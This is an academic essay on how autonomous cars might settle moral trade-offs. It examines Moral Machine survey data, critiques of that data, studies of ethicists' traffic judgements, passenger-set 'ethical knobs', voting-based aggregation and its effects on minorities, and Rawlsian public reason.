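Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets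 and strongly preferred to spare women.

Awad and colleagues describe these mostly as differences in weight, and they think the broad agreement within regions gives some hope of a consensus. But weights can matter a great deal when two preferences conflict. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* points out that in Eastern countries the preference for the young was weaker than the preference for people who obey the law, while in Southern countries the preference for high status was nearly as strong as the one for youth. If so, an elderly man who is crossing legally and a teenager who isn't might get different treatment in Tokyo and Toronto, even though people in both cities would rather spare the young and the law-abiding. (That ranking needs some care if it comes from the published chart of the clusters. The chart shows standardised scores,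 which measure how far a cluster departs from other countries and not how strong a preference is in itself.)

Some of the national differences would also make a poor moral standard. People in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more between characters of high and low status. Perhaps they are used to seeing poor people treated worse. If so, a car that copied their preferences would copy an injustice.

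The sample was self-selected, and most users were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population, nearly all the preferences kept their direction and order, so the skew in the sample may matter less than it seems. They still say policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

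### Whether people want cars to choose between victims

People using the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore whether a pedestrian is a man or a woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They asked roughly representative samples of people in the United States and Britain about one factor at a time, and analysed answers from 2,352 people. Some had to choose which group a car should kill, while others could also choose to have the car treat the two groups' lives equally.

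When participants had to choose whom to save, they gave much the same answers as Moral Machine users, and 87.7% saved women over men. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In a separate study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. The first took into account things like the number of people, and the second also took into account age, sex and status. Of the participants, 89.9% preferred the first. The result is weaker than it looks, because anyone who would let a car spare children but objects to it using sex or status would also have had to reject the second car.

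Awad and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature* that the wording had made equal treatment look attractive, because only the other two options mentioned killing someone. They suggested that one could just as accurately describe the equal option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option when the people differed in sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) or status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues noted that support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half the questions than with the original wording, and that on lawfulness the majority preference switched from equal treatment to sparing people who obeyed the law (53.1%).

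The original team also had unpublished data from sliders, which users could set for each factor after their 13 decisions. The midpoint meant that the factor should make no difference. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common setting for sex, fitness, inaction and whether to protect passengers or pedestrians, but not for species, number, age or lawfulness. People's slider settings clearly contradicted their earlier choices only on social status, where they had favoured high-status characters but then said status shouldn't count.

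The sliders aren't a neutral test either. They started at a position estimated from the user's forced choices, which may have acted as a suggestion, and users saw them only after 13 rounds of deciding who should die. But the dispute is narrower than either side suggests. When they can say so, people in both sets of data mostly want a car to ignore sex, fitness and status, and to save more people rather than fewer. Their views on age remain in doubt, because the answer depends on how the researchers ask.

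Tolmeijer and colleagues tried a different remedy in their 2023 survey by letting people say they had no preference. People did so in nearly one in five scenarios, far less often than Bigman and Gray's participants chose equality. Choosing equal treatment differs from having no preference because it is a moral position, which someone can hold very firmly. Tolmeijer and colleagues could not find any feature of the scenarios that explained when people would have no preference, so some of the answers in forced-choice surveys may be close to random.

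### Odds, weights and where a person is standing

Moral Machine users knew for certain who would die, but the outcomes of a real car's choices are never certain. An article about the experiment in The Conversation argued that preferences between outcomes that are certain give little guidance on risky ones, because they don't show how much more important it is to spare one person than another. Its example is a car that must choose between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner.

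If someone thinks a child's death is *k* times as bad as a pensioner's and judges by expected harm, the risk to the child counts as 0.1*k* and the risk to the pensioner as 0.5, so the car should protect the child only if *k* is above 5. On the Moral Machine, a person with a *k* of 1.1 and a person with a *k* of 20 would make the same choice whenever one child faced one pensioner, but here they would want the car to do opposite things. The figure of 0.49 doesn't distinguish them, because it measures how often people favoured the young, not how strongly.

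The criticism goes slightly too far if it means that such data can't reveal weights at all. Some dilemmas set one child against several pensioners, and a person who still spares the child has a *k* of at least the number of pensioners. Awad and colleagues made a similar point when they replied that their method measures priorities against each other, whereas Bigman and Gray asked about each one separately. But a user who completed one session saw only two dilemmas designed around age, far too few to estimate their *k*. An estimate for a whole country would hide how much its people differ. And people may not consider a 10% chance of a death to be a tenth as bad as a certain death, so even an accurate *k* might not predict what they would accept on the road.

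The Moral Machine's designers acknowledge this gap in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They describe a "statistical trolley problem", in which a car's small decisions about lane position add up over millions of miles. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. They concede that answers to all-or-nothing dilemmas don't settle which program is better and are only a starting point for researching that question.

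A utilitarian who counts only deaths has no reason to prefer either program, since 20 people die under each. Someone who cares about how the benefits are shared has a strong reason to prefer the one under which 15 passengers and 5 cyclists die, because it cuts deaths by about four fifths for passengers and three quarters for cyclists. Under the other, passengers are almost completely safe and cyclists are barely safer than before. So disagreement about theory sometimes does lead to disagreement about what the car should do in ordinary traffic, and these cases involve far more people than crash dilemmas do.

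A person's choice between those programs might also depend on whether she cycles to work. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports an experiment in which people judged the same crashes from different points of view. People judging as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those judging as passengers were the least willing. People became more willing from every point of view as the number of pedestrians rose. Once there were at least five, those judging as pedestrians and as observers agreed, but those judging as passengers were still somewhat less willing. Two people may therefore disagree about a crash even though they hold the same moral theory and each would give the other's answer in the other's position. This kind of disagreement is probably easier to deal with than a conflict of principles,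 because we can at least ask each person to imagine being in the other's position.

### Dilemmas as a test of a machine's ethics

Engineers who build a moral component into a car need a way to test whether it works. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that the most popular method is to run the program on simulated dilemmas, and predicts that this will continue as long as nobody proposes another objective test.

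LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, thinks that using answers from the Moral Machine as a benchmark is a category mistake, meaning that it treats one kind of thing as another. A benchmark in machine learning is a set of data and a way to score a program's performance on it. If the data are labelled photographs, a program that calls a cat a dog is wrong. If the data are answers from the Moral Machine, a high score means only that the program agrees with the average respondent, who may be wrong. Some researchers have nevertheless proposed automating decisions with voting systems built on those answers.

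He adds that philosophers did not design dilemmas to have correct answers. They change a detail, notice that people's intuitions change with it, and look for an explanation. If someone judges pulling the lever differently from pushing the man, philosophers can use the trolley problem to work out what might explain the difference. Scoring a car on its response to such a case is therefore a misuse of the case.

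LaCroix's claim that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design seems too strong. Utilitarians think the trolley problem has a right answer, and LaCroix allows in a footnote that dilemmas could validate a machine if people had established that utilitarianism was correct. It is enough for his argument that people disagree about the right answers in the cases that make good dilemmas, because nobody can mark a test without agreed answers.

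Someone who doesn't believe in objective moral facts might reply that public approval is the closest thing there is to an answer key. LaCroix accepts this up to a point, but complains that researchers who measure approval tend to present it as ethics. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that without moral facts there would be nothing for an ethical benchmark to measure. On either view, the practical danger is that a company could advertise its car as ethical because it had matched a poll.

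Designers can still test a car's ethics on cases where practically everyone agrees, such as driving onto an empty pavement to avoid a child in the road. A planner with a strict ban on using pavements would fail that test, and its designers would learn something useful from the failure.

### Philosophers and ethicists on ordinary traffic

Crash dilemmas are designed to divide people, so they may exaggerate how much people disagree about driving. Researchers at North Carolina State University and elsewhere have tried everyday cases instead. In the Agent-Deed-Consequence model they use, people judge a situation by the character and intentions of whoever acts (the agent), whether the action follows the rules (the deed), and how things turn out (the consequence). One might expect virtue ethicists to care most about the agent, deontologists about the deed, and consequentialists, including utilitarians,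 about the consequence.

In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read two short stories. In one, a parent who is either caring or abusive is late taking a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent stops or speeds up, and then either arrives on time or has a minor crash. In the other, a man who is kind or cruel to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the vet, obeys or ignores a stop sign, and arrives safely or causes an accident. The versions covered every combination of good and bad character, driving and outcome. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how acceptable the driver's conduct was.

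All three factors affected the ratings. Keeping the rule added 2.73 points on average, and a good outcome added 1.08. A caring driver who broke the rule scored 4.59, almost the same as a bad driver who kept it (4.67).

The participants had also rated how much they cared about people's motives, about rules and duties, and about happiness and suffering. The researchers used these ratings to sort the participants into virtue ethicists, deontologists and utilitarians. They expected each group to give extra weight to its own factor but found no significant sign of this, which they took as a hint of a "universal core" in moral judgement about traffic. One of the researchers, Veljko Dubljević, put it more strongly in NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions?*, saying of the different schools that "they all reached the same conclusions".

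In September 2026 the group published a larger study, *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026). They recruited ethicists who had submitted work to a bioethics journal and analysed answers from 457 of them. About half read slightly adapted versions of the same two stories, and the rest watched them as animated clips. Again, the participants' preferred theories made no significant difference to how they weighed the three factors. The researchers concluded that ethicists tend to agree about low-stakes traffic cases, and that this makes it feasible to design cars around shared judgements.

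The paper also includes a study of 146 students with no formal training in moral philosophy, who watched clips on a 360-degree screen. The table shows how many points each factor added to the ratings.

| Participants and format | Good character instead of bad | Rule kept instead of broken | Good outcome instead of bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 274 philosophers, text (2025) | about +2.1 | +2.73 | +1.08 |
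| 231 ethicists, text (2026) | +1.06 | −1.37 | +1.97 |
| 226 ethicists, video (2026) | +3.72 | +1.66 | +0.13 |
| 146 students, surround video (2026) | +3.27 | +0.88 | +0.73 |

The students' figures are for what they personally found acceptable. The 2025 figure for character is worked out from the paper's test statistic.

Ethicists who read the stories thought better of drivers who broke the rule, while those who watched them thought better of drivers who kept it. The two effects differ by about 3 points on a ten-point scale. Outcomes mattered a lot to readers and hardly at all to viewers. Whether the ethicists read a paragraph or watched a cartoon affected their judgements much more than the theories they held.

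Oddly, the 2026 readers disagreed sharply with the 2025 readers, although the two groups were similar and read nearly the same text. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation. They suggest that some readers may have seen rolling past a stop sign as a breach of convention rather than a moral wrong, which is plausible but would apply equally to the philosophers of 2025. With a reversal this large, researchers should check the data carefully and run another replication before anyone relies on either figure.

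### Whether they really agreed

The claim of convergence rests on a missing interaction. The researchers could not detect any effect of people's moral theories on how much each factor moved their ratings. But people could disagree sharply without producing an interaction. Suppose half the utilitarians in a sample think speeding up for a yellow light is trivial and the other half think it outrageous, and the deontologists split in the same way. The average effect of breaking the rule would then be identical in both groups, so there would be no interaction.

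Pflanzer and colleagues observed more variation within the theoretical groups than between them. In the story about the yellow light, the version people read and the group they belonged to together explained about 49% of the variation in their ratings. The other half was variation among people who had read the same version and supposedly held the same theory. Some of that is noise, such as different ways of using a ten-point scale, but much of it could be real disagreement. In the story about the cat, the same two factors explained only about 8%, and the researchers set that story aside when they retested their hypotheses. The NC State press release's phrase "same conclusions" is hard to reconcile with either figure.

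Even the narrower finding, that theory doesn't affect the weights, is less secure than it sounds, because the researchers may not have measured people's theories. In 2025 they put 58% of the philosophers in the "virtue ethics" group. These people agreed strongly with nearly everything. They scored higher than the deontologists on caring about rules, and higher than the utilitarians on caring about happiness and suffering. They look more like pluralists, or people who tend to give high ratings. Only 37 participants counted as deontologists, so any comparison between rule-keeping and rule-breaking has 18 or 19 of them on each side.

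The 2026 study had three groups of nearly equal size, each with over 140 ethicists, which is an improvement. But the researchers assigned people to groups by comparing them with the rest of the sample. An ethicist could count as a deontologist because she cared about rules more than the others did, even if she cared about outcomes more than rules. The answers also fitted the intended three-way division rather poorly.

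There are also statistical reasons for caution. Detecting a difference between groups in the size of an effect takes a much larger sample than detecting the effect itself. For several other null results, Cecchini and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a model with an effect and one without it, and so can provide positive evidence that an effect is absent. They don't report one for the ethicists' theories. The paper also reports the test of those theories for text and video together. If deontologists reacted more strongly to rules in both formats, but upwards in the video and downwards in the text, the two reactions could have cancelled out.

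The students' responses favour convergence, because a model in which theory did not change how they responded to the different versions fitted the data about 63 times better (the Bayes factor) than one in which it did. But theory did significantly affect how acceptable students found the drivers' conduct overall. This matters because a car needs a decision about whether to take an action, and a rating of 5 may mean "acceptable" to one group and "not quite" to another.

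The students labelled deontologists also rated drivers who broke rules slightly higher, by 0.39 points, which is odd for deontologists, and the consequentialists made no significant distinction between good and bad outcomes. The study's design may explain both results. The researchers left out the versions in which character, conduct and outcome were all good or all bad. In the remaining versions, two in three rule-breakers were good people, but only one in three rule-keepers was. Character had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so a simple comparison would make rule-breaking look better even to someone who disapproved of it. The same imbalance would hide a preference for good outcomes, because good people were also more common in the versions that ended badly. If the comparisons didn't correct for this, neither result reveals much about the students' theories.

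Agreement would also have been fairly easy to reach in these stories. They made drivers bad by having them abuse a child or treat a stray dog cruelly, and no moral theory offers much support for either. The researchers admit that such strong cues may have inflated the effect of character. Nobody died, and no driver had to put one person at risk to spare another, which is where moral theories tend to differ. Cecchini and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the convergence would hold at higher stakes.

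All the drivers were human, too. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* cites several studies which suggest that people want cars and human drivers to make similar choices in road dilemmas, so judgements about rules and outcomes may carry over reasonably well to cars. Character, the only factor that consistently mattered, is harder to transfer because a car has no child to neglect. The researchers propose that a car's driving style could serve as its character, for instance how gently it brakes or whether it gives way at junctions. That may be right, but participants' reactions to an abusive parent are weak evidence of how they would react to a car that brakes late.

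Finally, participants knew how each journey ended. Pflanzer and colleagues point out that this exposes the ratings to moral luck, the tendency to judge a risky decision more harshly when it turns out badly. A driver who speeds up for a yellow light and gets the child to school has taken the same risk as one who does the same and crashes. The car has to decide before anyone knows the outcome, so its designers need a judgement about the risk.

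A better test of agreement would ask each person how much weight to give risk against delay, and then publish the spread of answers. Researchers could show ethicists, cyclists and taxi passengers the same clip of a car coming up behind a cyclist, tell them the chance of a collision at each passing distance, and ask how long the car should wait before it may pass leaving only a metre. If nearly everyone's answer fell between 20 and 40 seconds, engineers could choose 30 without offending many people, whatever moral theories the participants held. If the answers ran from 5 seconds to never, the participants would have a serious disagreement to settle, even if the average utilitarian and the average deontologist both said 30.

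## How to choose one framework when people disagree

If people's answers about how long a car should wait behind a cyclist range from 5 seconds to for ever, whoever writes the software still has to pick a figure. Some people see this as a reason to keep human drivers. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reasonable people disagree about how a car should distribute risk.
2. Every car in a fleet has to follow the same framework.
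3. It is illegitimate to impose a framework on people who reasonably reject it.
4. So each driver should be left to decide for herself.

People do disagree, but less than crash dilemmas suggest. Most people want a car to ignore sex and social status, for example. They differ more over whether age should matter, whether to prioritize passengers or pedestrians, and how much delay is justified to avoid a small risk.

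The second premise is only partly true. A company can program its cars to weigh moral considerations differently in Tokyo and Toronto, just as it has them drive on different sides of the road, and it could let each passenger choose the weights. But a cyclist can't choose which car comes up behind her, so the room she gets will depend on whichever framework that car uses.

The third premise is too strong. Many people sincerely think a 30 km/h limit is too slow, and the police may still fine them for ignoring it. The limit is legitimate because a public body set it, and people who dislike it can campaign and vote against it. A more plausible, weaker premise is that nobody should impose a framework on people who had no say in it. That premise supports a fair complaint against a company that decides in private how much weight its cars give to delay.

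But the same complaint applies to human drivers. The cyclist had no say in whether the man behind her thinks bicycles belong on the road, and she can't find out before he overtakes. Drivers impose their moral intuitions on strangers all day, and less predictably than software does. A city can measure how much room an automated fleet leaves cyclists and demand more, but it can't inspect or regulate the private opinions of half a million drivers.

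Differences among human drivers limit how far one mistake can spread, which is an advantage. A fleet that gives the wrong weight to cyclists' safety repeats that mistake with every cyclist in town. But mistakes are much harder to find and correct when drivers differ, so this advantage seems smaller than that of being able to fix the whole fleet.

### Letting passengers choose

Software could give people a choice without making them drive. In 2017 the legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that a passenger would set in advance. At one end, the car would put other people's lives first; at the other, its passengers' lives; and in the middle, it would treat everyone alike. The passenger could take as long as she liked to choose, and a court would know who had made the choice.

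People would probably choose a problematic framework. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The number of pedestrians saved mattered a lot, since only 23% of people in the second survey approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

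In the third survey, 259 people rated how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a relative to save more people.

In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several programs, first by how moral each was, then by how comfortable they would be with other people's cars using it, and finally by how likely they would be to buy it. A program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for likelihood of buying.

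Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person is tempted to make a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. In 2017, Gogoll and Müller used a dilemma of this kind to argue that the state should make one setting mandatory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone both walks and rides in cars, and that each person's yearly chance of dying on the road is 10 in a million when all cars treat people alike. Anyone who turns her knob to protect herself lowers her own risk by 1 and adds a total of 3 to other people's, spread so thinly that nobody notices. Whatever the others do, she is safer if she turns it. But if they all turn it, each person's risk falls by 1 because of her own setting and rises by 3 because of everyone else's, which brings it to 12. They would all be better off under a law that fixed the knob in the middle, where cars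 treat people alike.

The argument that everyone gains from a mandatory setting assumes that people face similar risks. A man who rides everywhere and never walks might be safer if every car put its passengers first, while a child too young to order a car would face more danger and get little of the benefit. A mandatory setting may still be right, but the reason would be fairness to the child, since the man doesn't gain from it.

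People don't seem to want such a law either. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked 376 people whether the law should enforce these sacrifices, average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario. In their last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. The researchers warn that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the switch to safer cars.

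That harm could be much larger than the benefit. Suppose again that driverless cars would cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 60, and that a law requiring them to sacrifice passengers would save one more life a year. If the law delayed the cars by one year, 40 more people would die, and the law would take 40 years to save as many. This is a good reason not to delay driverless cars over the crash setting, but a much weaker reason to leave everyday risk choices alone, since giving cyclists more room is unlikely to put off many buyers.

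The surveys are also old, and Bonnefon and colleagues expected that attitudes might change. They also asked about buying driverless cars, but people who ride in them today mostly hail a taxi, so the operator chooses the setting. An operator has to answer to regulators and the public as well as its passengers, which may make it less selfish than a private buyer, although only the passengers pay it.

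In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, the philosophers Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane raise a further objection to free choice. They think people would program their own cars to save people like themselves, or more likely their own families. The majority would then get extra protection simply because more cars belonged to people like them.

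A knob that passengers could turn only towards protecting people outside the car would avoid most of these problems. A passenger could tell her car to wait behind cyclists for longer than the law requires, or to put her own life second, but she could not ask for the opposite. Some people might well use it, since about two in five participants in the Osnabrück experiment chose to sacrifice themselves every time. But she shouldn't be able to make that choice for a child in the back seat, and waiting longer behind cyclists would delay other drivers who hadn't agreed to it.

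### Putting it to a vote

If one setting has to apply to everybody, perhaps everybody should vote on it. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that does this, starting with about 18.25 million choices that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine.

They then fitted a model to each person's choices. The model describes an outcome as a list of 23 numbers, *x*, which record such things as how many girls, elderly men or dogs would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Person *i* has a weight for each number, and the full list of weights is βᵢ. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score for that person, βᵢ · x. The chance that she prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* depends on the difference between the scores:

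P(i prefers x to z) = Φ(βᵢ · x − βᵢ · z)

The function Φ turns the difference into a probability, which is 50% if the scores are equal and about 84% if *x* scores one point higher. The next step is to average the weights of all *N* people:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

In a dilemma, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what it should do.

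Averaging makes the system fast enough for a car, which can't poll 1.3 million models in a split second. It also loses little accuracy. The researchers found that the system's choices matched the results of a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

That test assumes the individual models are right. In simulations, the system found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices from each voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Moral Machine users made only about 14 choices each, so their models must be fairly rough. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people, and they cite later work that improved the models by assuming voters have something in common.

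They claim only that the system can make "credible" decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that they never equate a credible decision with an ethical one.

### Five ways to count the same opinions

Even if everyone's opinions were admirable, someone would have to decide how to count them. Suppose 100 people vote on what a car should do when it comes up behind a cyclist: pass closely (A), pass wide (B) or wait (C). Of these voters, 45 rank the options A, B, C; 35 rank them C, B, A; and 20 rank them B, C, A.

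Plurality voting counts only first choices, so A wins with 45 votes. In a runoff between the two leading options, A and C, the 20 people who wanted B prefer C to A, so C wins by 55 to 45. A Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so B wins with 120 points, while A and C get 90 each. A different option wins under each rule, even though people's preferences are the same.

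Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Let the three groups score (A, B, C) as (10, 9, 0), (0, 10, 100) and (0, 10, 9), which fits their rankings. To get the total for C, multiply each group's score by its share of the voters:

0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.20 × 9 = 36.8

B gets 9.55 and A gets 4.5, so C wins easily, but only because the second group used much bigger numbers. If an engineer rescales each group's scores to run from 0 to 1, B wins.

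| Method | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 45 | 20 | 35 | A |
| Runoff between the top two | 45 | out | 55 | C |
| Borda count | 90 | 120 | 90 | B |
| Weighted sum of raw scores | 4.5 | 9.55 | 36.8 | C |
| Weighted sum of rescaled scores | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.53 | B |

Perhaps the second group gave waiting 100 because they think a close pass could kill someone, while the first group cares only about a minute's delay. Rescaling would then hide how much more serious the second group's concern is. Or perhaps the second group exaggerated to get its way, and rescaling would correct for that. The engineer can't tell which is true from the scores alone. If she keeps the scores as they are, she assumes that a point means the same to each group, and if she rescales them, she assumes that each group has equally much at stake, so either way she makes a moral judgement about how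 much each group's concerns should count.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once the system has averaged all the voters into a single model, the same option is a winner under plurality, the Borda count and several other common rules. The choice among these rules stops mattering because averaging removes the patterns of disagreement, like those among the three groups, that make voting rules give different results. The averaged model represents something like one typical voter with some random variation.

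Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that aggregation, meaning any procedure for turning many verdicts into one, is never morally neutral. People also have to decide who gets a vote and how to measure what voters want. In Baum and Slavkovik's view, collecting preferences only moves the hard moral questions, often to a place where they are less visible.

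Some methods are still better than others. In head-to-head votes, B beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 65 to 35, so people who want a compromise have good reason to choose B. People can also agree on a method in advance, as they do for elections. They would need to do this before anyone looks at the data, because an engineer who has seen all five results can pick the winner by picking the method.

### Voting among moral theories

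A regulator who can't decide which moral theory is right faces the same arithmetic, even if she consults nobody. Suppose she is 45% confident in one theory, 35% in another and 20% in a third, and that they score the options as the three groups did. One proposal is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, which means multiplying each theory's score for an option by her confidence in that theory and choosing the option with the highest total:

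E(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ × sᵢ(a)

Here *pᵢ* is her confidence in theory *i* and *sᵢ(a)* is option *a*'s score under that theory. This method is appealing because a theory she thinks is probably false can still determine her choice if a great deal is at stake. Someone who doubts that animals matter morally may still decide not to eat meat, because eating it would be terrible if she is wrong, and she gives up little by avoiding it if she is right.

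The method requires all the theories to share a scale, and it isn't clear that they can. A utilitarian can score a close pass by its expected injuries and the time it saves. A deontologist may say that it violates the cyclist's rights, and there is no agreed way to convert a rights violation into minutes. The philosopher William MacAskill therefore treats the problem as a vote among theories and suggests a Borda count, which needs only rankings and tends to avoid options that are unacceptable under even one theory. Under a simpler rule, "my favourite theory", the regulator follows the theory she has most confidence in. In the example, she would choose B by the Borda count and A by her favourite theory.

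Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried this with Moral Machine answers from 51,122 people who had completed all 13 dilemmas. They wrote three utilitarian and three deontological principles. One of the utilitarian principles is that the car should save as many years of life as possible. To apply it, the researchers assumed that children were 10, adults 35 and elderly people 60, and that everyone would otherwise live to 85. A child therefore counted for 75 years and an elderly person for 25.

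The researchers estimated how strongly people believed in each principle from how often their choices fitted it. They then gave each principle seats in an imaginary 100-member parliament in proportion to that support, and had the parliament vote on the dilemmas. With a Borda count, members could also give zero points to an option if their principle didn't apply to it. On average, the Borda count seemed to satisfy more principles than the alternatives.

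Kuilman and colleagues rightly draw only limited conclusions from these results, which varied widely between dilemmas and depended heavily on how the researchers had formulated the principles. Virtue ethics got no seats because nobody knew how to turn it into a formula. The three utilitarian principles often favour the same action, so splitting utilitarianism into three may have given it more influence than it would have had as a single principle. Splitting deontology into more principles could have increased its influence in the same way.

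### What happens to a minority

Averaging can also be unfair to minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed the averaging step in Noothigattu's system. They imagined a population of two groups, with everyone in a group having the same weights, and counted only the cases in which the groups disagree. A minority of 30% always gets its way in less than 30% of those cases, and its share shrinks as the groups grow further apart.

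To see why, think of each group's weights as an arrow of fixed length. The wider the angle φ between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the average arrow lies between the two but closer to the majority's. The minority's share of the disputes works out as:

share = (1/φ) × arctan[ α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ) ]

Averaging protects a minority least when it differs most from everyone else. A 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes if the groups disagree in half of all cases, but only about 13% if they disagree in five cases out of six.

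These figures depend on people reporting their views honestly. If they don't, the majority can shift its reported weights away from the minority's so that the average exactly matches what the majority wanted. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. In a summary with the same title, Feffer (2023) explains that a stable outcome exists only if the majority is large enough and the groups' true views are close enough. Otherwise, both sides have a reason to keep changing their answers.

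Real populations don't divide into two uniform groups. Few people would bother to game an online survey, but they might if they knew it would set the rules for every car in the country. Minorities are also in more danger from a vote on driving rules than from many other votes. If most voters ride in cars and few cycle, cyclists are outvoted and then have cars passing close to them.

For a single number, such as how many seconds to wait behind a cyclist, a median is much harder to manipulate than an average. Suppose five people answer 5, 15, 30, 40 and 300 seconds. The average is 78 and the median is 30. If the last person says 3,000 instead, the average rises to 618 but the median is still 30. However, a minority's answers can have no effect on the median. If 60% of people say 10 seconds and 40% say a minute, the median is 10 seconds.

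Feffer and colleagues also discuss random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person by lot and follows her preferences. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, and if the system draws lots afresh for each case, a 30% minority can expect to get its way in 30% of disputes. They concede that people may not like having a stranger decide for them. But roughly the same thing already happens on the road, where a cyclist is subject to the moral views of whichever driver is behind her. Children and everyone else who doesn't drive are excluded from making those decisions.

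*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies rules that aim for proportional results for minorities over a series of decisions. In a small experiment on Moral Machine data, with 100 rounds of voting, a single model trained on everybody's answers performed much like approval voting, which counts how many voters approve of each option. The paper takes this as a sign that such models favour majorities.

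Proportional shares make good sense for dividing a city's parks budget, but less sense for crash dilemmas. Whether the car hits a man on the pavement could depend on which voters lost the previous dilemma. That can be fair to the voters but unfair to the man, who could reasonably object that their earlier loss has nothing to do with him.

### Deliberation and public reason

A vote counts people's opinions as they are, but people give up some opinions after discussing them. John Rawls's idea of public reason concerns what people may appeal to in that discussion. He argued that citizens of a free society will always hold different religions and philosophies, so they should justify basic political decisions by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. He was mainly concerned with constitutions, but the idea extends naturally to traffic.

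"A cyclist has no car body to protect her" is a public reason because people can see why it matters whatever their philosophy. A deontologist can reasonably reject "Only total happiness matters", so that is not a public reason. On this view, a framework can be legitimate even for people who would have chosen a different one, provided its defenders can justify it in terms those people accept. This is a direct reply to the third premise of the argument from disagreement.

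Public reason is better for ruling out bad justifications than for setting exact values. The cyclist's safety and the passenger's time are both public reasons, but reasonable people can still disagree about how long the car should wait. Whoever runs the discussion may also label views they dislike as unreasonable.

Savulescu and colleagues offer a more detailed procedure, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP). It borrows Rawls's method of adjusting principles and considered judgements to fit each other, but the judgements come from the public and the result is a policy. They argue that cars should not simply do what most people want, because most people have at times wanted terrible things. But ignoring the public, they argue, would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few", because philosophers also rely on intuitions and disagree among themselves.

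Researchers first screen surveys of public attitudes, checking that the sample represents the whole population, that people understood the question and had time to think, and that the answers don't change with the wording. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. Policymakers, with help from ethicists, lawyers and citizens' juries, then compare the attitudes that pass these checks with the main moral theories. If an attitude is popular and several theories support it, there is a strong case for letting it shape policy. If most reasonable theories reject it, policymakers should ignore it, however popular it is.

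The philosophers test this on the Moral Machine results, and add a preference for saving non-disabled people that one of them had found in other research.

| Public preference | Kantian view | Utilitarian view | Contractualist view | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against, on a strict reading | For | For | A strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Against | For | For, at least when the age gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
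| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Ignore it |
| Save non-disabled people | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for the most severe disabilities | Needs more research |

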